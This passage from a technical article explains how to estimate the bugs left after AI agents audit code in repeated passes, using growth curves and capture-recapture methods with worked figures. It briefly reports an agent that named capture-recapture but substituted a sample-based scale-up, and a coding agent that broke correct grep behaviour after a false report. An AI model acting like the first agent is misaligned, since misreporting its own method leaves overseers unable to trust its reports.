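The researchers wrote a planner that divides the work without using a language model. It scores each file mainly by its connections to functions in other files, and also by its length and number of functions. It gives each of the most complex files its own pass and groups most of the rest by directory, with a median of seven files per group. This produced 740 passes over 4,468 files. The planner also skipped 197 generated files in one repository. A mechanical list lets anyone see and question such an exclusion.

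Paina and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the simplest, one agent session audited a whole repository from a basic prompt. In the second, each of the 740 passes had a short prompt that named its files. The third, the full harness, added detailed instructions, a description of the project, the full text of the assigned files and extracts of related code.

| Model | Arrangement | Recall | Precision | Findings | Cost |
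|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One session | 0.6% | 17.4% | 86 | $94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Passes, short prompt | 5.3% | 8.0% | 1,656 | $487 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Full harness | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One session | 0.9% | 32.3% | 65 | $1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Passes, short prompt | 5.8% | 8.3% | 1,826 | $18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Full harness | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 | $15 |

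In single sessions, Sonnet stopped after reporting about four findings per repository. Dividing the work raised its recall about ninefold and cut the cost per finding from $1.09 to $0.29. With the full harness, that cost fell to $0.12.

Precision here is the share of findings that match a maintainer's fix, so it can be low even if most findings are true. Some findings are false, though. A panel of AI judges checked 100 findings per model from the full harness and rejected 35 of Sonnet's and 10 of Luna's.

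The comparison does not fully separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it. The passes cost five times as much as the single sessions with Sonnet, and about 18 times as much with Luna. The comparison did not include single sessions repeated to the same total cost. But spending alone cannot explain the results, since the full harness found more than the plain passes for less money.

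### Why full coverage is not full recall

In *PROBE*, the planner assigned every file on its list to a pass, yet the highest recall for any model was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. Luna's results show how much recall depends on the quality of the reading. Its list of completed passes would have looked the same at the lowest and highest reasoning effort, because it made the same passes over the same files, but recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3% and the cost rose from $8 to $131.

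Recall is the product of three shares:

recall = a × c × d

Recall is a × c × d, where a is the share of true instances that lie in a listed unit, c is the share of those instances whose unit the agent has read, and d is the share of instances in read units that the agent recognizes. Reading every listed unit raises c to 1 but doesn't change a or d. If the list covers 96% of the instances and the agent recognizes 90% of the instances it reads, recall is about 86% even when every unit is ticked off.

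The baseline in *MExAS* that read every document still failed to recognize some instances. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) likewise separates evidence that agents answering research questions never found from evidence they found but did not use correctly. More reading can fix only the first problem, and the second requires a better method or a second reader.

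Some defects involve more than one unit. If one file adds support for a new date format but nobody updates the table of supported formats in another, each file can still look correct on its own. In *PROBE*, missing entries in such tables made up 5.1% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 0.7% of the agents' findings. Failures to pass an option or other setting on to another function made up 2.0% of the fixed bugs and 0.7% of the findings.

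Dividing the task into files may not be the cause, since each agent could open the whole repository and the full harness supplied extracts of related code. Paina and colleagues suggest that people more often notice bugs that cause visible failures when they run a program. About 15% of the maintainers' bugs, compared with about 5% of the agents' findings, appear only in a particular environment or when someone inspects the output or uses the program interactively. An agent that only reads code has little chance of finding such bugs, however small the units are.

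A second layer with different units can catch some of what the first one misses. One layer might list every supported format and check that it appears in every table that should include it. Another might list every option in the manual and run the program with each. The list of options would have given the agents auditing the Linux tool `less` a specific reason to check the eleven options that did nothing.

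The list may also be incomplete. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats a web search as a table to fill in, with a row for each thing found and a column for each fact about it. Each cell is marked missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable. Marking items as unreachable would be useful in a repository too, since a file that won't open would otherwise stay unread forever or be wrongly ticked off.

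The system measures coverage as the share of known cells that it has filled, with an allowance for tables that have no rows yet. If it has found 12 regulators and filled in all four facts about each, coverage is 48/48, or 100%. Finding a thirteenth regulator lowers coverage to 48/52, or 92%. The researchers point out that this figure covers only known rows and does not show that the list is complete.

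On 200 questions that each ask for a full table, SearchOS found 79.7% of the correct entries, compared with 74.2% for the best of five other systems. Both figures use the best of three runs per question. SearchOS also differs from the other systems in how it schedules agents and in the search instructions it stores, and the researchers did not test the coverage record by itself.

### When the list is enough

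An agent can stop when it finishes the list if both a and d are close to 1. This requires a mechanical way to list every place an instance could be, and a test that the agent rarely gets wrong. Replacing a deprecated function can meet both conditions if the type checker covers all the code and nothing looks up functions by name at runtime. Once the agent has read every unit, none is still unsure, and the build and tests pass with the function deleted, there is little reason to search again.

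A sweep for unsafe calls meets only the first condition, and a general search for bugs meets neither. In both cases, the owner also needs an estimate of what the agent missed in the units it read.

The list should still come first, because unread units can distort the estimate. Suppose that all five passes in the invented audit had skipped the same 60 of the 400 files. The number of new findings per pass would still have fallen from 31 to 4, and nothing in the results would show that those files had been missed. A log of which files each pass had read would show this, and the agent could read the missing files before anyone estimated what was left.

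## Estimating what remains from the falling rate of finds

Once the logs show that an agent has read every file, the fall in new findings from pass to pass can help estimate how much is left to find. Software testers similarly track how many defects they find each week. Since the early 1970s, they have used software reliability growth models to estimate from these counts how many defects remain. A growth model is a curve fitted to the total number of defects found as testing effort increases, then extended to predict later finds.

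### Three curves and their assumptions

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, proposed one of the earliest models. It assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, that all of them are equally likely to cause a failure, and that testers repair each one perfectly as soon as it appears. The failure rate is then proportional to the number of faults left:

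failure rate = φ(N − n)

Here n is the number of faults already repaired and φ is each fault's contribution to the failure rate. If a program starts with 50 faults and testers have repaired 40, failures come at a fifth of the original rate, so the average wait for the next one is five times as long. Under this model the search has a definite end, because the rate falls to zero when testers find the last fault.

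Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, replaced the stepwise fall with a smooth one. The expected number of finds by effort t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the expected total after unlimited effort and b sets how quickly the search approaches it. Each unit of effort finds the same fraction of whatever remains. The expected remaining number is a·e^(−bt), so a tester can pick an acceptable number and work out how much more effort it will take to get there.

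Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, used a curve with no ceiling:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ₀ is the initial rate of finds, and θ sets how quickly that rate falls as finds accumulate. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) explains that the curve suits programs in which some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testers find those faults early, and each later repair improves the program less. Because the curve never levels off, it doesn't estimate how many faults remain, so a tester can only stop when the rate of finds is low enough.

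Musa and Ackerman recommend stopping when the failure rate falls to a target, whichever curve is used, and suggest choosing the target that minimizes the combined cost of testing and later failures. In their worked example, testers had seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The exponential curve gave a most likely total of 105 failures. It also predicted that about 5 more hours would bring the failure rate down to the target, or at most 10.2 more hours with 95% confidence.

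### Fitting the exponential curve to the invented audit

The invented audit suits the Goel-Okumoto curve in one respect. Its five passes used the same instructions on an unchanged repository, so each pass can count as one unit of effort. The passes produced 31, 12, 8, 5 and 4 new findings, in that order.

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) gives equations for fitting the curve to grouped data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a and b that make the observed numbers most probable. The equations simplify when each pass is one unit of effort. Let q = e^(−b), the fraction of the remaining findings that a pass misses.

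1. Count how many passes came before each finding. The 31 findings from the first pass score 0, the next 12 score 1, and so on. The scores add up to 59, so the average over 60 findings is 0.983.
2. Find the q for which the curve gives the same average over five passes, by solving q/(1 − q) − 5q⁵/(1 − q⁵) = 0.983. Trial and error gives q ≈ 0.561, so b ≈ 0.578. Each pass catches about 44% of what remains.
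3. Calculate the total: a = 60/(1 − q⁵) = 60/0.9445 ≈ 63.5.
4. Subtract the 60 already found, which leaves about 3.5. A sixth pass should catch 44% of those, or about 1.5.

| Pass | New findings | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.8 |

The fit looks acceptable. By a chi-square test, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 60% of the time. But the curve underestimates the count for the last pass, and that pass matters most for predicting the next one. The actual counts fall faster than the curve at first and more slowly later, as expected if some findings are easy to find and others hard.

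The overlap between passes contradicts the assumption of equal detectability much more clearly. If each of 63.5 findings had a 44% chance of turning up in any given pass, only about one would turn up in all five, but in the audit ten did. The growth curve doesn't reflect this overlap because it uses only the date of each first find.

Wood's formula gives a 90% interval of about 61 to 70 for the total. The interval assumes an exponential shape, so it is too narrow if that shape is wrong. The total also counts findings, some of which may be false. If the owner checked the 60 and found 80% of them true, scaling the remaining 3.5 by the same share would give 2.8 true instances. This correction assumes that later findings are as likely to be true as earlier ones, but Dong's repeated audits give reason to doubt that.

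### The same past and different futures

The Musa-Okumoto curve fits the five passes even better, with values of 31.2, 11.8, 7.4, 5.4 and 4.3. The data are about 2.4 times as probable under this curve as under the exponential one, but that difference is too small to settle which curve is right.

The choice of curve greatly affects when to stop, though. Over the next five passes, the exponential curve predicts a total of about 3 new findings and the logarithmic curve about 14. If the owner stops when the forecast for the next pass drops below one new finding, the audit ends after six passes under the exponential curve and after 20 under the logarithmic curve.

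Paina and colleagues faced the same problem with real data when they estimated how many of the bugs in their January 2025 snapshots maintainers would eventually fix. They used 17 of the 20 repositories, with 2,445 fixed bugs in total. They recorded each fix by its position in the repository's sequence of bug-fixing commits, including commits that fixed newer bugs, rather than by calendar date. The monthly number of such commits varied from 175 to 378, so if they had used dates, a month with little bug-fixing could have been mistaken for a sign that few bugs remained.

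They fitted three curves. The exponential assumes that every remaining bug has the same constant chance of being fixed at each bug-fixing commit. The Weibull lets that chance rise or fall over time, and the lognormal allows a much longer tail of late fixes. The researchers then extended each curve, assuming that maintainers keep fixing bugs at the same pace:

| Bugs fixed | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
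|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Eventually | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 13% at five years and 30% at ten, but by a factor of 57 for the eventual total. According to Paina and colleagues, the data do not put a finite upper limit on that total. A curve that ended with the 18-month window would have fitted the data equally well and implied no further fixes.

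The lognormal fitted best. To test the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the first half of every repository's sequence and predicted how many of the observed fixes would fall in the second half. The actual number was 1,049. All three curves predicted too few, with the exponential at 928, the Weibull at 957 and the lognormal at 1,008. The exponential was also the least stable. Its estimate of each bug's chance of being fixed at a given commit dropped from 0.0019 to 0.0011 when the researchers included the second half.

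A good fit inside the window doesn't make the lognormal's eventual total believable. Its fitted values imply that half of the bugs would remain unfixed after about 6 million bug-fixing commits in a repository, but the busiest repository had only 979 in 18 months. Paina and colleagues use the five- and ten-year figures instead, because they assume that bugs found in the far future matter little. Those figures cover only bugs that maintainers will fix, since bugs that nobody ever fixes don't appear in the data.

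### How well the curves predicted real defects

Wood tested growth models on four software releases at Tandem, a maker of business computers designed to run without interruption. The company recorded new defects and hours of test execution each week. Wood compared the number of defects predicted to remain with the number found in the first year after release. The predictions below come from the Goel-Okumoto curve.

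| Release | Predicted remaining | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Release 2 was a preliminary version that few customers used, and it overlapped with Release 3, which added new functions. When Wood treated the two as one release that had received extra code partway through, the prediction was 33 and the actual number was 28.

These results are impressive, but they probably overstate what a tester could expect on a new project. Wood compared nine curves, three measures of effort and three fitting methods on the same releases, and adjusted the method for individual releases. Wood made those adjustments during testing rather than with hindsight, but acknowledges that no single method worked for every release.

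The choice of curve made a large difference. In Release 1, testers found 100 defects before release and customers and staff found 34 more, for a total of 134. Several of the curves gave these totals along the way:

| Curve | Total predicted after 10 weeks (75 found) | Total predicted after 20 weeks (100 found) |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 98 | 133 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 102 |
| Gompertz | 96 | 112 |
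| Musa-Okumoto | 140 | 160 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 213 |
| Pareto | 757 | 462 |

The delayed S-shaped curve, which allows for a slow start to testing, predicted a total below the number of defects already found. The Pareto curve did worst, even though it realistically assumes that some faults are easier to find than others and that testers tend to find those first. The Musa-Okumoto curve doesn't give a total, so Wood used its value at the point where the Goel-Okumoto curve would have found 90% of the remaining defects. This makes its figures hard to compare with the others.

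The table also shows how unreliable early estimates are. After ten weeks of Release 1, the Goel-Okumoto curve gave an estimate of 98 total defects. Seven weeks later, testers alone had found more than that. For Release 3, the curve's estimate fell from 163 to 84 in the last four weeks. Wood found that estimates usually stabilized about 60% of the way through testing. This is of limited help in a sweep, because finding the 60% mark requires knowing when the search should end. Even late in testing, the 90% intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining defects.

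With too little data, the fit can fail. *Software models*, a study of the Jelinski-Moranda model, reports that maximum likelihood sometimes gives an infinite number of faults. The exponential curve also gives an infinite total if the number of new findings per pass does not fall. If each of five passes brings 12 new findings, for example, the data show no sign of a ceiling. Musa and Ackerman advise applying the method only to sizable components, and their example is 5,000 lines with five faults per thousand, or about 25 faults.

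The simple models also assume that a repair removes one fault and adds none, but Wood notes that repairs introduce new defects, which testers are less likely to catch because they retest the repaired code less thoroughly. A sweep that only reports findings avoids this problem. If an agent fixes the code between passes, some later findings may be defects it introduced, as when a coding agent changed correct behavior in grep after a false report. The running total then includes both old and new faults, so its slope no longer shows how many old ones are left.

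### Checking a curve against its own forecasts

No curve is best for every software project. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, found that different models can give very different answers about future reliability, and proposed techniques for choosing a model for each application. One way to choose is to use each curve to predict the next result before it is known, and track which curve's predictions are most accurate.

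The invented audit has enough passes for a small test of the two curves. The table shows what they would have predicted after each pass, using only the data available then.

| After pass | Goel-Okumoto total | Goel-Okumoto forecast for next pass | Musa-Okumoto forecast for next pass | New findings in next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 60.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4 |
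| 5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Not run |

The exponential curve's estimate of the total rose with every pass, and by the end the audit had found more than the first two estimates predicted. Its forecasts were too low each time, adding up to 10 new findings over three passes when the audit found 17. The logarithmic forecasts added up to 17.6. Three forecasts are not many, but they are a better reason to prefer the logarithmic curve than its slightly closer fit to past data.

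The owner could also correct the exponential forecast, a step called recalibration, instead of discarding it. The simplest way is to multiply the next forecast of 1.5 by 1.7, because 17 is about 1.7 times 10, and expect about 2.6 new findings. The correction works only if the curve keeps making the same kind of error.

Another option is to combine curves. In *Applying Reliability Models More Effectively*, Lyu and Nikora (1992) counted more than 40 existing models, none of which worked best across projects. They combined the predictions of three: Goel-Okumoto, which tended to be optimistic about reliability; Musa-Okumoto, which could err either way; and Littlewood-Verrall, which tended to be pessimistic. They tried a plain average, the middle prediction, a fixed weighting that favored the middle prediction, and weights that changed with each model's recent accuracy.

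Lyu and Nikora tested these combinations on older failure records and on data from Jet Propulsion Laboratory projects, including the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and found them consistently satisfactory. In the invented audit, a plain average of the two curves predicts about 2.5 new findings for the sixth pass. But averaging cancels errors only when they point in opposite directions. If an agent never recognizes one kind of unsafe call, every curve fitted to its findings omits those calls, and so does the average.

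The safest way to use a growth curve is to predict only the next pass, then refit the curve afterwards. The two curves' predictions for pass six differ by only two findings, although the exponential curve gives a total of 63.5 and the other gives no total. The owner may be able to decide whether two or four more findings justify another pass without knowing which curve is right. A claim that only 3.5 findings remain depends entirely on the exponential shape.

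### What counts as effort for an agent

Wood's predictions were good only when based on execution time, the time that test programs spent running. In Release 4, the curve fitted to calendar time gave no answer until week 15, when it predicted a total of 457. By week 19 its prediction had fallen to 85, compared with 52 from execution time and an actual count of 51. Counting test cases also worked badly, because testers ran many short automated tests early on, and a day-long test usually puts more strain on a program than a one-minute test.

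Elapsed time has the same weakness for an agent as calendar time, since an agent finds nothing while it waits for a slow tool or a rate limit. Passes, tokens and files read are more useful candidates for measuring effort.

Passes work well as a unit of search effort if every pass uses the same model, prompt, harness, reasoning setting and list of files. Otherwise they can be as misleading as test cases. In *PROBE*, GPT-5.6 Luna's 740 passes produced 2,027 findings at its lowest reasoning setting and 6,636 at its highest.

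A token count accounts for passes of different lengths, but the billed total includes text that the model processes again at every step. A better count would include each piece of source text once per pass and record reasoning tokens separately. The number of files read is easy to log, but a skim and a close reading count the same. An owner with a long enough record can compare the measures, as Wood did, to see which gives the most stable forecasts.

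The estimate also requires the agent to search the same material repeatedly. When an agent reads 400 files for the first time, the number of finds per file shows which files have problems, but not how many problems the agent missed. If it starts with the most complicated files, finds may drop off steeply even though it has read nothing twice. A growth curve fitted to that drop would wrongly suggest that few problems remain, when the drop came from the order in which the agent read the files.

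A fitted curve is no longer valid if the model or the prompt changes, because the rate b depends on how well the agent searches, and the total a counts only what that agent, with those instructions, would ever report. For example, a curve fitted to the Rust audits that Momeu and Sen ran without specific instructions would have predicted no reports of unnecessary unsafe code, but a prompt that named the problem produced 28.

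A jump like that is at least easy to notice. A change that makes the agent less thorough, such as a cheaper model or a lower reasoning setting, is more dangerous because the drop in finds looks like a sign that the search is nearly complete. The harness should record the configuration of every pass, and the owner should start a new curve when it changes. The new curve must count everything the new configuration finds, including items already on the merged list. Otherwise, its first pass will seem to find little only because an earlier agent had already found the same items.

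Near-identical passes, like those of Dong's auditor at temperature zero, don't help either, because a curve fitted to them levels off no matter how many defects remain. The passes need to be separate attempts that follow the same instructions but can vary in what they find.

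## Estimating what remains from the overlap between separate searches

Capture-recapture estimates a total from how much separate searches overlap, so it uses the repeat findings that a growth curve ignores. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry marks. If most do, the population is not much larger than the first catch. In a sweep, each pass is a catch, and a finding that turns up again is a marked animal.

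### The two-search estimate

Suppose one search reports n₁ items, a second reports n₂, and m items appear in both. If the second search is equally likely to find every item, whether or not the first one found it, then m/n₁ estimates the second search's recall. Its n₂ findings are therefore about m/n₁ of the total N, which gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. In the invented audit, the first pass reported 31 findings and the second 30, with 18 in common. The second pass repeated 58% of the first pass's findings, so its 30 findings should be about 58% of the total. That makes the total 31 × 30 / 18, or about 52.

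El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a table with one unknown cell:

| | Pass 2 found it | Pass 2 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 found it | 18 | 13 |
| Pass 1 missed it | 12 | ? |

If the passes are independent, the two rows have the same proportions, so the unknown cell is 12 × 13 / 18, or about 8.7. Adding the 43 known findings again gives about 52. Three of the four cells are counted, but the fourth depends on the assumption of independence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which considers the method for incomplete agent logs, warns that the total always rests on an assumption that the data cannot test.

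The statistician Douglas Chapman modified the formula to reduce its bias in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the audit, this gives 32 × 31 / 19 − 1, or about 51. It also works when the searches share no findings, whereas the simpler formula would divide by zero. The usual 95% interval for Chapman's estimate runs from 42 to 60. Its lower end is below the 43 findings already on the list, so the interval is rough when the overlap is this small.

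By the fifth pass, the audit had 60 distinct findings, so an estimate of 51 or 52 was too low. Pairs of passes share 19 findings on average, which also implies a total of about 51, so the low estimate wasn't due to an unlucky first two passes. Some of the 60 may be false, but removing those would lower the estimate as well as the count.

### Why the estimate is often too low

Suppose a repository has 100 unsafe calls, half of them obvious and half obscure. Each pass catches an obvious call 90% of the time and an obscure one 10% of the time. A pass then finds about 50 calls, and two passes share about 41, nearly all of them obvious. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the passes have found 59 calls, so the owner would conclude that 2 remain when the true number is 41.

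More generally, if every item has its own chance of detection and that chance is the same in both passes, the estimate tends towards

N / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of those chances divided by the square of their average. In the example v is 0.64, and 100/1.64 is 61.

El-Emam and Laitenberger measured the effect by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. They tried 48 combinations of defects and inspectors, with 1,000 simulated inspections of each. In four of the combinations, both inspectors had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one:

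| Hard defects among the 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of Chapman's estimate | 0% | −27% | −53% | −73% |

When all 30 are hard to find, they are again equally detectable, but two inspectors usually find none in common, so the overlap provides almost no information.

Shared habits cause the same problem. If every pass reads the first files carefully and skims the rest, the passes will agree about the first files and miss the same calls elsewhere. An item that no pass can recognize never affects the overlap. The Rust audits without specific instructions missed unnecessary unsafe code in this way.

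### What pushes the estimate up

When two searches tend to find different items, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose the 100 calls are half database queries and half shell commands. One agent finds 90% of the queries and 10% of the commands, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 50 calls, but they share only about 9, so the estimate rises to 278.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier work on citations in mathematics textbooks. One program extracted citations by label and another by name. Only 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, largely because an author needs to give only one of the two. This small overlap made the total look larger than it was.

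False findings also inflate the estimate, because a false finding that only one pass reports adds to n₁ or n₂ but not to m. If each of the first two passes in the audit had five false findings that the other did not report, the correct values of n₁, n₂ and m would be 26, 25 and 18, and the estimate would fall from 52 to 36. Merging errors can raise or lower the estimate. Failing to recognize three shared findings as the same would cut the overlap to 15 and raise the estimate to 62. Wrongly treating three pairs of different findings as the same would raise the overlap to 21 and lower the estimate to 44.

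Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect of false matches on a much larger scale. They studied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, which is about 175,000 files of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. About 200 volunteers began to simplify it, partly by deleting definitions and lemmas that nothing else used. One edit deleted eight items after a text search had missed uses of six of them in the same files where they were defined. Another edit restored those six three minutes later.

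The compiler's output records nearly every use, so the researchers could compare an estimate with an almost complete list. In 1,000 randomly chosen files, that list contained 74,660 uses of items from other files. A simple text search proposed 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 were correct, a precision of 81.8%. Estimating the total from the overlap between the compiler's list and this text search gives about 91,300 uses, which is 22% too high. With a more careful text search, which had 87.4% precision, the estimate was 14% too high.

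These errors depend only on precision, because when one list is complete, the estimate divided by the true total equals 1 divided by the other list's precision. Recall cancels out, so the difference between the simple search's 16% and the careful search's 45% had no effect on the estimates. The comparison shows how false matches inflate an estimate, but it doesn't test capture-recapture on two incomplete lists, which is the situation in an audit.

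The study also shows that a narrow interval can be misleading. For the simple search, the 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, far above the true 74,660. It was narrow because the lists were long, and it did not account for false matches.

An owner should therefore check the findings and merge duplicates before calculating anything. If the passes all had the same instructions, the main remaining source of error is likely to be that some items are easier to find than others, and the two-search estimate is best treated as a minimum. This makes a low estimate of what remains a poor reason to stop, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

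### Letting detectability vary

With more than two passes, the owner can use models that drop some of the assumptions. Biologists distinguish four:

| Model | Are all items equally easy to find? | Are all searches equally good? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mt | Yes | No |
| Mh | No | Yes |
| Mth | No | No |

The t stands for time, because trapping may go better on some days than others, and the h stands for heterogeneity, meaning that some animals are easier to detect than others. The two-search formula assumes the Mt model.

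Fitting M0 to all five passes of the invented audit gives an estimated total of about 62 items, close to the exponential growth curve's 63.5, and a 50% chance of finding any given item in a pass. But M0, like that curve, assumes that all items are equally easy to find, and it fits the overlap just as badly. It predicts about 9 singletons, but the audit has 20. Mt would fit no better, because the passes reported almost equal numbers of findings. The data suggest that some items are harder to find than others, so Mh is the natural choice.

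The jackknife is a common way to estimate the total under Mh. It looks at how the count would shrink with fewer passes:

1. Leave out one pass at a time. The only findings lost are the singletons from that pass. The audit has 20 singletons in five passes, so leaving out a pass loses 4 on average, and the count drops from 60 to 56.
2. Assume that the number still missing is inversely proportional to the number of passes. If x findings are missing after five passes, then 1.25x were missing after four.
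3. The difference, 0.25x, must equal the 4 findings that the extra pass added. So x is 16, and the total is 76.

A second-order version also leaves out passes two at a time, which allows a more complicated relationship between passes and missing items. It gives a total of about 83, and the standard statistical test for choosing between versions favors it here.

| Method, all five passes | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
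|---|---|---|
| M0 | 62 | 2 |
| First-order jackknife | 76 | 16 |
| Second-order jackknife | 83 | 23 |

The jackknife reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example with 50 obvious and 50 obscure calls, five passes would find about 70 of the 100. The first-order jackknife would give an estimated total of about 84, and the second-order one about 92.

### What software inspections showed

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of these methods in software engineering back to the early 1970s. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed that developers plant artificial defects in a program and see what share of them testers find. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. In 1973, S. L. Basin compared the defects found by two testers, without planting any.

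In 1992, Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to 13 inspections of software requirements and designs. In each inspection, several people read the same document separately and listed its defects. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments in which 12 and 13 NASA professionals read requirements documents with known defects. Each document had 15 to 29 real defects, which people had made while writing it or discovered later in development, and which the experimenters had put back. Six to eight inspectors read each document. The researchers took every possible group of two inspectors, then every group of three, and so on, to see how the accuracy of the estimates depended on group size.

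Small groups gave estimates that were far too low:

| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | −45% | −34% |
| Mh jackknife | −52% | −28% |

With four or more inspectors, the best models were those that allowed for some defects being easier to find than others, with median errors between 5% and 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors, and using the jackknife estimator for groups of four or five. Another type of estimator, developed by Anne Chao, was often closer on average but sometimes far too high, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the true number. Also allowing for differences between inspectors improved the estimates little, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced.

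The researchers also tried to correct the bias by multiplying their estimates by a factor calculated from past documents. Scaling up estimates also increases their variance. For example, doubling the results of an estimator that is usually 50% too low quadruples their variance. After the correction, some estimates were still far too low and others were far too high.

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the software studies evaluated estimators, and most of those recommended the Mh jackknife. There was little experience of using the method in real projects.

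An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that requires inspectors to find at least 57% of a document's defects. If they find 20 out of 30, the true share is 67%. An estimate of 24 total defects would give a share of 83%, but the document passes either way. If they had found only 16, the true share would be 53%, but the same estimate would give 67% and the document would wrongly pass. In the simulations, Chapman's formula performed best of the six estimators for this decision, and better than the common practice of never inspecting a document twice.

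These results give a rough minimum of four passes for a sweep. That many may not be enough, since four runs of the same agent can search in more similar ways than four people do.

### A stopping rule for crowdtesting

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents iSENSE, a system with a stopping rule based on capture-recapture, and tests it on real projects. In crowdtesting, a company pays online workers to try out an app and report bugs. iSENSE groups the reports into batches of eight in order of arrival, treats each batch as a separate search, and updates its estimate of the total number of bugs after each one. It closes the task when the number of bugs found reaches the estimate and the estimate has stayed the same for two batches in a row.

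The test used 46,434 reports from 218 tasks on a large Chinese platform. Of five estimators, one based on Mth was the most reliable. The table compares its median error with that of a Rayleigh curve, a type of growth model:

| Share of reports received | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSENSE | −29% | −8% | −4% | 0% |
| Rayleigh curve | −50% | −23% | −14% | −13% |

In at least half of the tasks, the rule ended the search only after workers had found every bug in the record, and the median saving was 30% of the reports. The share of bugs found had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. When the estimate did not have to stay the same for two batches, the system occasionally performed very badly.

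But Wang and colleagues' total for each task included only the bugs that workers had reported by the time the task closed. The study therefore shows that the rule can predict when further reports from the same crowd will add nothing, which can save money, but it doesn't show that the apps had no other bugs.

The same formula gives a total of about 77 for the invented audit. To calculate it, a harness needs only a table with a row for each pass and a column for each finding. The harness should also do the arithmetic. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task that told an agent to use capture-recapture to estimate how many distinct documents several sources held. In its first run, the agent named the method but scaled up from a small sample instead. It never used the document fingerprints it had downloaded, which could have revealed the overlap.

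### Making the passes less alike

An owner can reduce shared habits by varying how each pass searches:

- A random file order for each pass prevents every pass from giving the same files the most attention.
- Different tools miss different things. The text search that led to the mistaken deletions in the Lean project skipped names that followed a dot, which the compiler resolves correctly.
- New instructions can reveal a whole category that earlier passes missed, as happened in the Rust audits.
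- A different model may recognize calls that the first one always misjudges.

Each pass should still cover the whole repository and use the same definition of an unsafe call. Giving one agent the database queries and another the shell commands would make them specialists, and their small overlap would inflate the estimate. If the owner wants specialists, at least two should search for each kind of call, and the owner should estimate each kind separately and add the results. Takamatsu and colleagues also recommend separate estimates, because their simple text search found 97% of the uses within a file but only 16% of those in other files. But splitting the findings too finely leaves only a few items in each overlap, so a single match can change the estimate greatly.

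Changing the model doesn't guarantee a different search. In the C files that Pushkar and colleagues tested, recall fell from 91% with one vulnerability to 39% with nine for the larger Qwen2.5 model, and from 70% to 15% for the smaller one. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same tendency. If models that stop early also report the same obvious flaws first, their agreement will make the list look more complete than it is.

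Some calls are hard for every model to find, and others can't be found just by reading the code, such as those whose names the program assembles while running. Varying the agents that read the code won't bring either kind into the estimate. With more varied models, each may also add its own false findings, which inflate the estimate until someone removes them. Passes with different configurations also can't share a growth curve.

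One way to get both is to run the similar passes first and then add a very different one. The owner can treat the merged list from the similar passes as the first search and the new pass as the second. Suppose all 60 findings in the invented audit are true, and a sixth pass using a different model and different tools reports 30 true findings. If 27 of them are already on the list, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 27, or about 67. If only 12 are, the estimate is 150, and the first five passes probably shared a blind spot.

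## Estimating the chance of a new find from things found only once

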